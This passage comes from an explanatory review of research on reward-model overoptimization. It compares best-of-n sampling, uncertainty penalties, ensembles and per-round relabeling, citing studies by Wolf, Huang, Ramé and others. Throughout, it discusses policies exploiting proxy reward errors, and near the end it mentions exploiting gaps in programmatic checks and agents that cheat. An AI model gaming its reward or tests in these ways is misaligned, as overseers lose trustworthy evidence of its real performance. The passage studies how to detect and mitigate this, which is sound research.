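With the weak reward model, best-of-n made all four models worse, while the pessimistic method prevented this and sometimes improved accuracy. With the strong reward model, the pessimistic method never beat best-of-n and was clearly less accurate with Mistral.

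The comparison also favors the pessimistic method because the researchers used its best β but fixed n at a very high value for best-of-n. They acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly when n is also well tuned. They suspect that tasks scored only as right or wrong leave the pessimistic method little room to improve on best-of-n, since their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal on such tasks.

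The penalty's main practical benefit may be that the developer doesn't need to know when to stop sampling, although they must choose β instead. The baseline was best-of-n with no ensemble or uncertainty penalty. Testing all of these methods on one saved pool of responses would take little compute.

### New labels in every round

Merging weights, selecting cautiously and penalizing disagreement all work with a fixed set of preferences, whereas new labels can correct an error that every reward model shares. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, the gold model labeled fresh pairs of responses from the latest policy at the start of each round, so each new reward model could learn from the kinds of responses the previous round's optimization had produced.

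The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over the rounds, though most methods improved little after the third. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence whether the reward model trained on all the preference data, a sample from every round, or only the newest data. In all three cases, the policy had restarted from its original weights.

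The reward model trained on only the newest data held up better under optimization than the first-round model. Both were trained on preferences for 1,000 instructions, so the size of the training set can't explain the difference. The newer model probably did better because its data included responses from an optimized policy. Pooling the data from all rounds worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but it requires more training in every round.

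Ensembles helped less. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of the models from successive rounds gave no significant improvement over using the latest model alone. Averaging their weights gave similar results, differing only at medium divergences, so WARM's advantage over score averaging did not clearly carry over to this setting. With 160-million-parameter models, the results from using the mean or the minimum score both improved substantially and, by the fourth round, came close to those from pooling the data.

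By the fourth round, a quarter of the mean score came from the first reward model, which had not been trained on any responses from an optimized policy. A fairer test of whether ensembles still help after retraining would be to train several reward models with different seeds on all the data available in each round, then compare their mean and penalized scores with a single model's score.

The study meets some standards for a fair comparison. Most results use eight seeds, and the researchers compared gold reward at similar KL divergences, but they used the same KL coefficient for every method.

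Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, gold reward fell again in the second round, and its average never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights allowed steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable method.

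Average scores also did not show all of the remaining overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards and found that the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence in every round.

A penalty needs no new labels, which cost money when people provide them. Ensemble disagreement might help a developer decide which responses to label, though Sun and colleagues had more success with this than Gleave and Irving did.

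### Larger models, checkable answers and agents

It is unclear how far these comparisons apply to the largest language models. Wolf and colleagues' policy had only 410 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues sampled from models of up to about 7 billion parameters without training them. A larger reward model may make fewer errors, but a more capable policy may find the remaining ones more easily, so a penalty could help either more or less than it did in these experiments.

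Huang and colleagues used correct answers to judge the final responses, but a learned reward model still selected those responses. If a program instead checks the answers during training and supplies the whole reward, there is no learned score to be uncertain about. The policy can still exploit a gap in the check, such as a missing test case, but five copies of the same program would all return the same result. Measuring disagreement could help only if the checks differed or if a learned reward model supplied part of the reward.

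An ensemble of reward models would need more compute to score agents than to score single responses, because every member has to process a long record of the agent's actions. The experiments by Ramé, Huang, Wolf and their colleagues all involved single responses to prompts, so they can't show whether reward models would disagree more about an agent that cheats than about one that solves a task in an unfamiliar but legitimate way.
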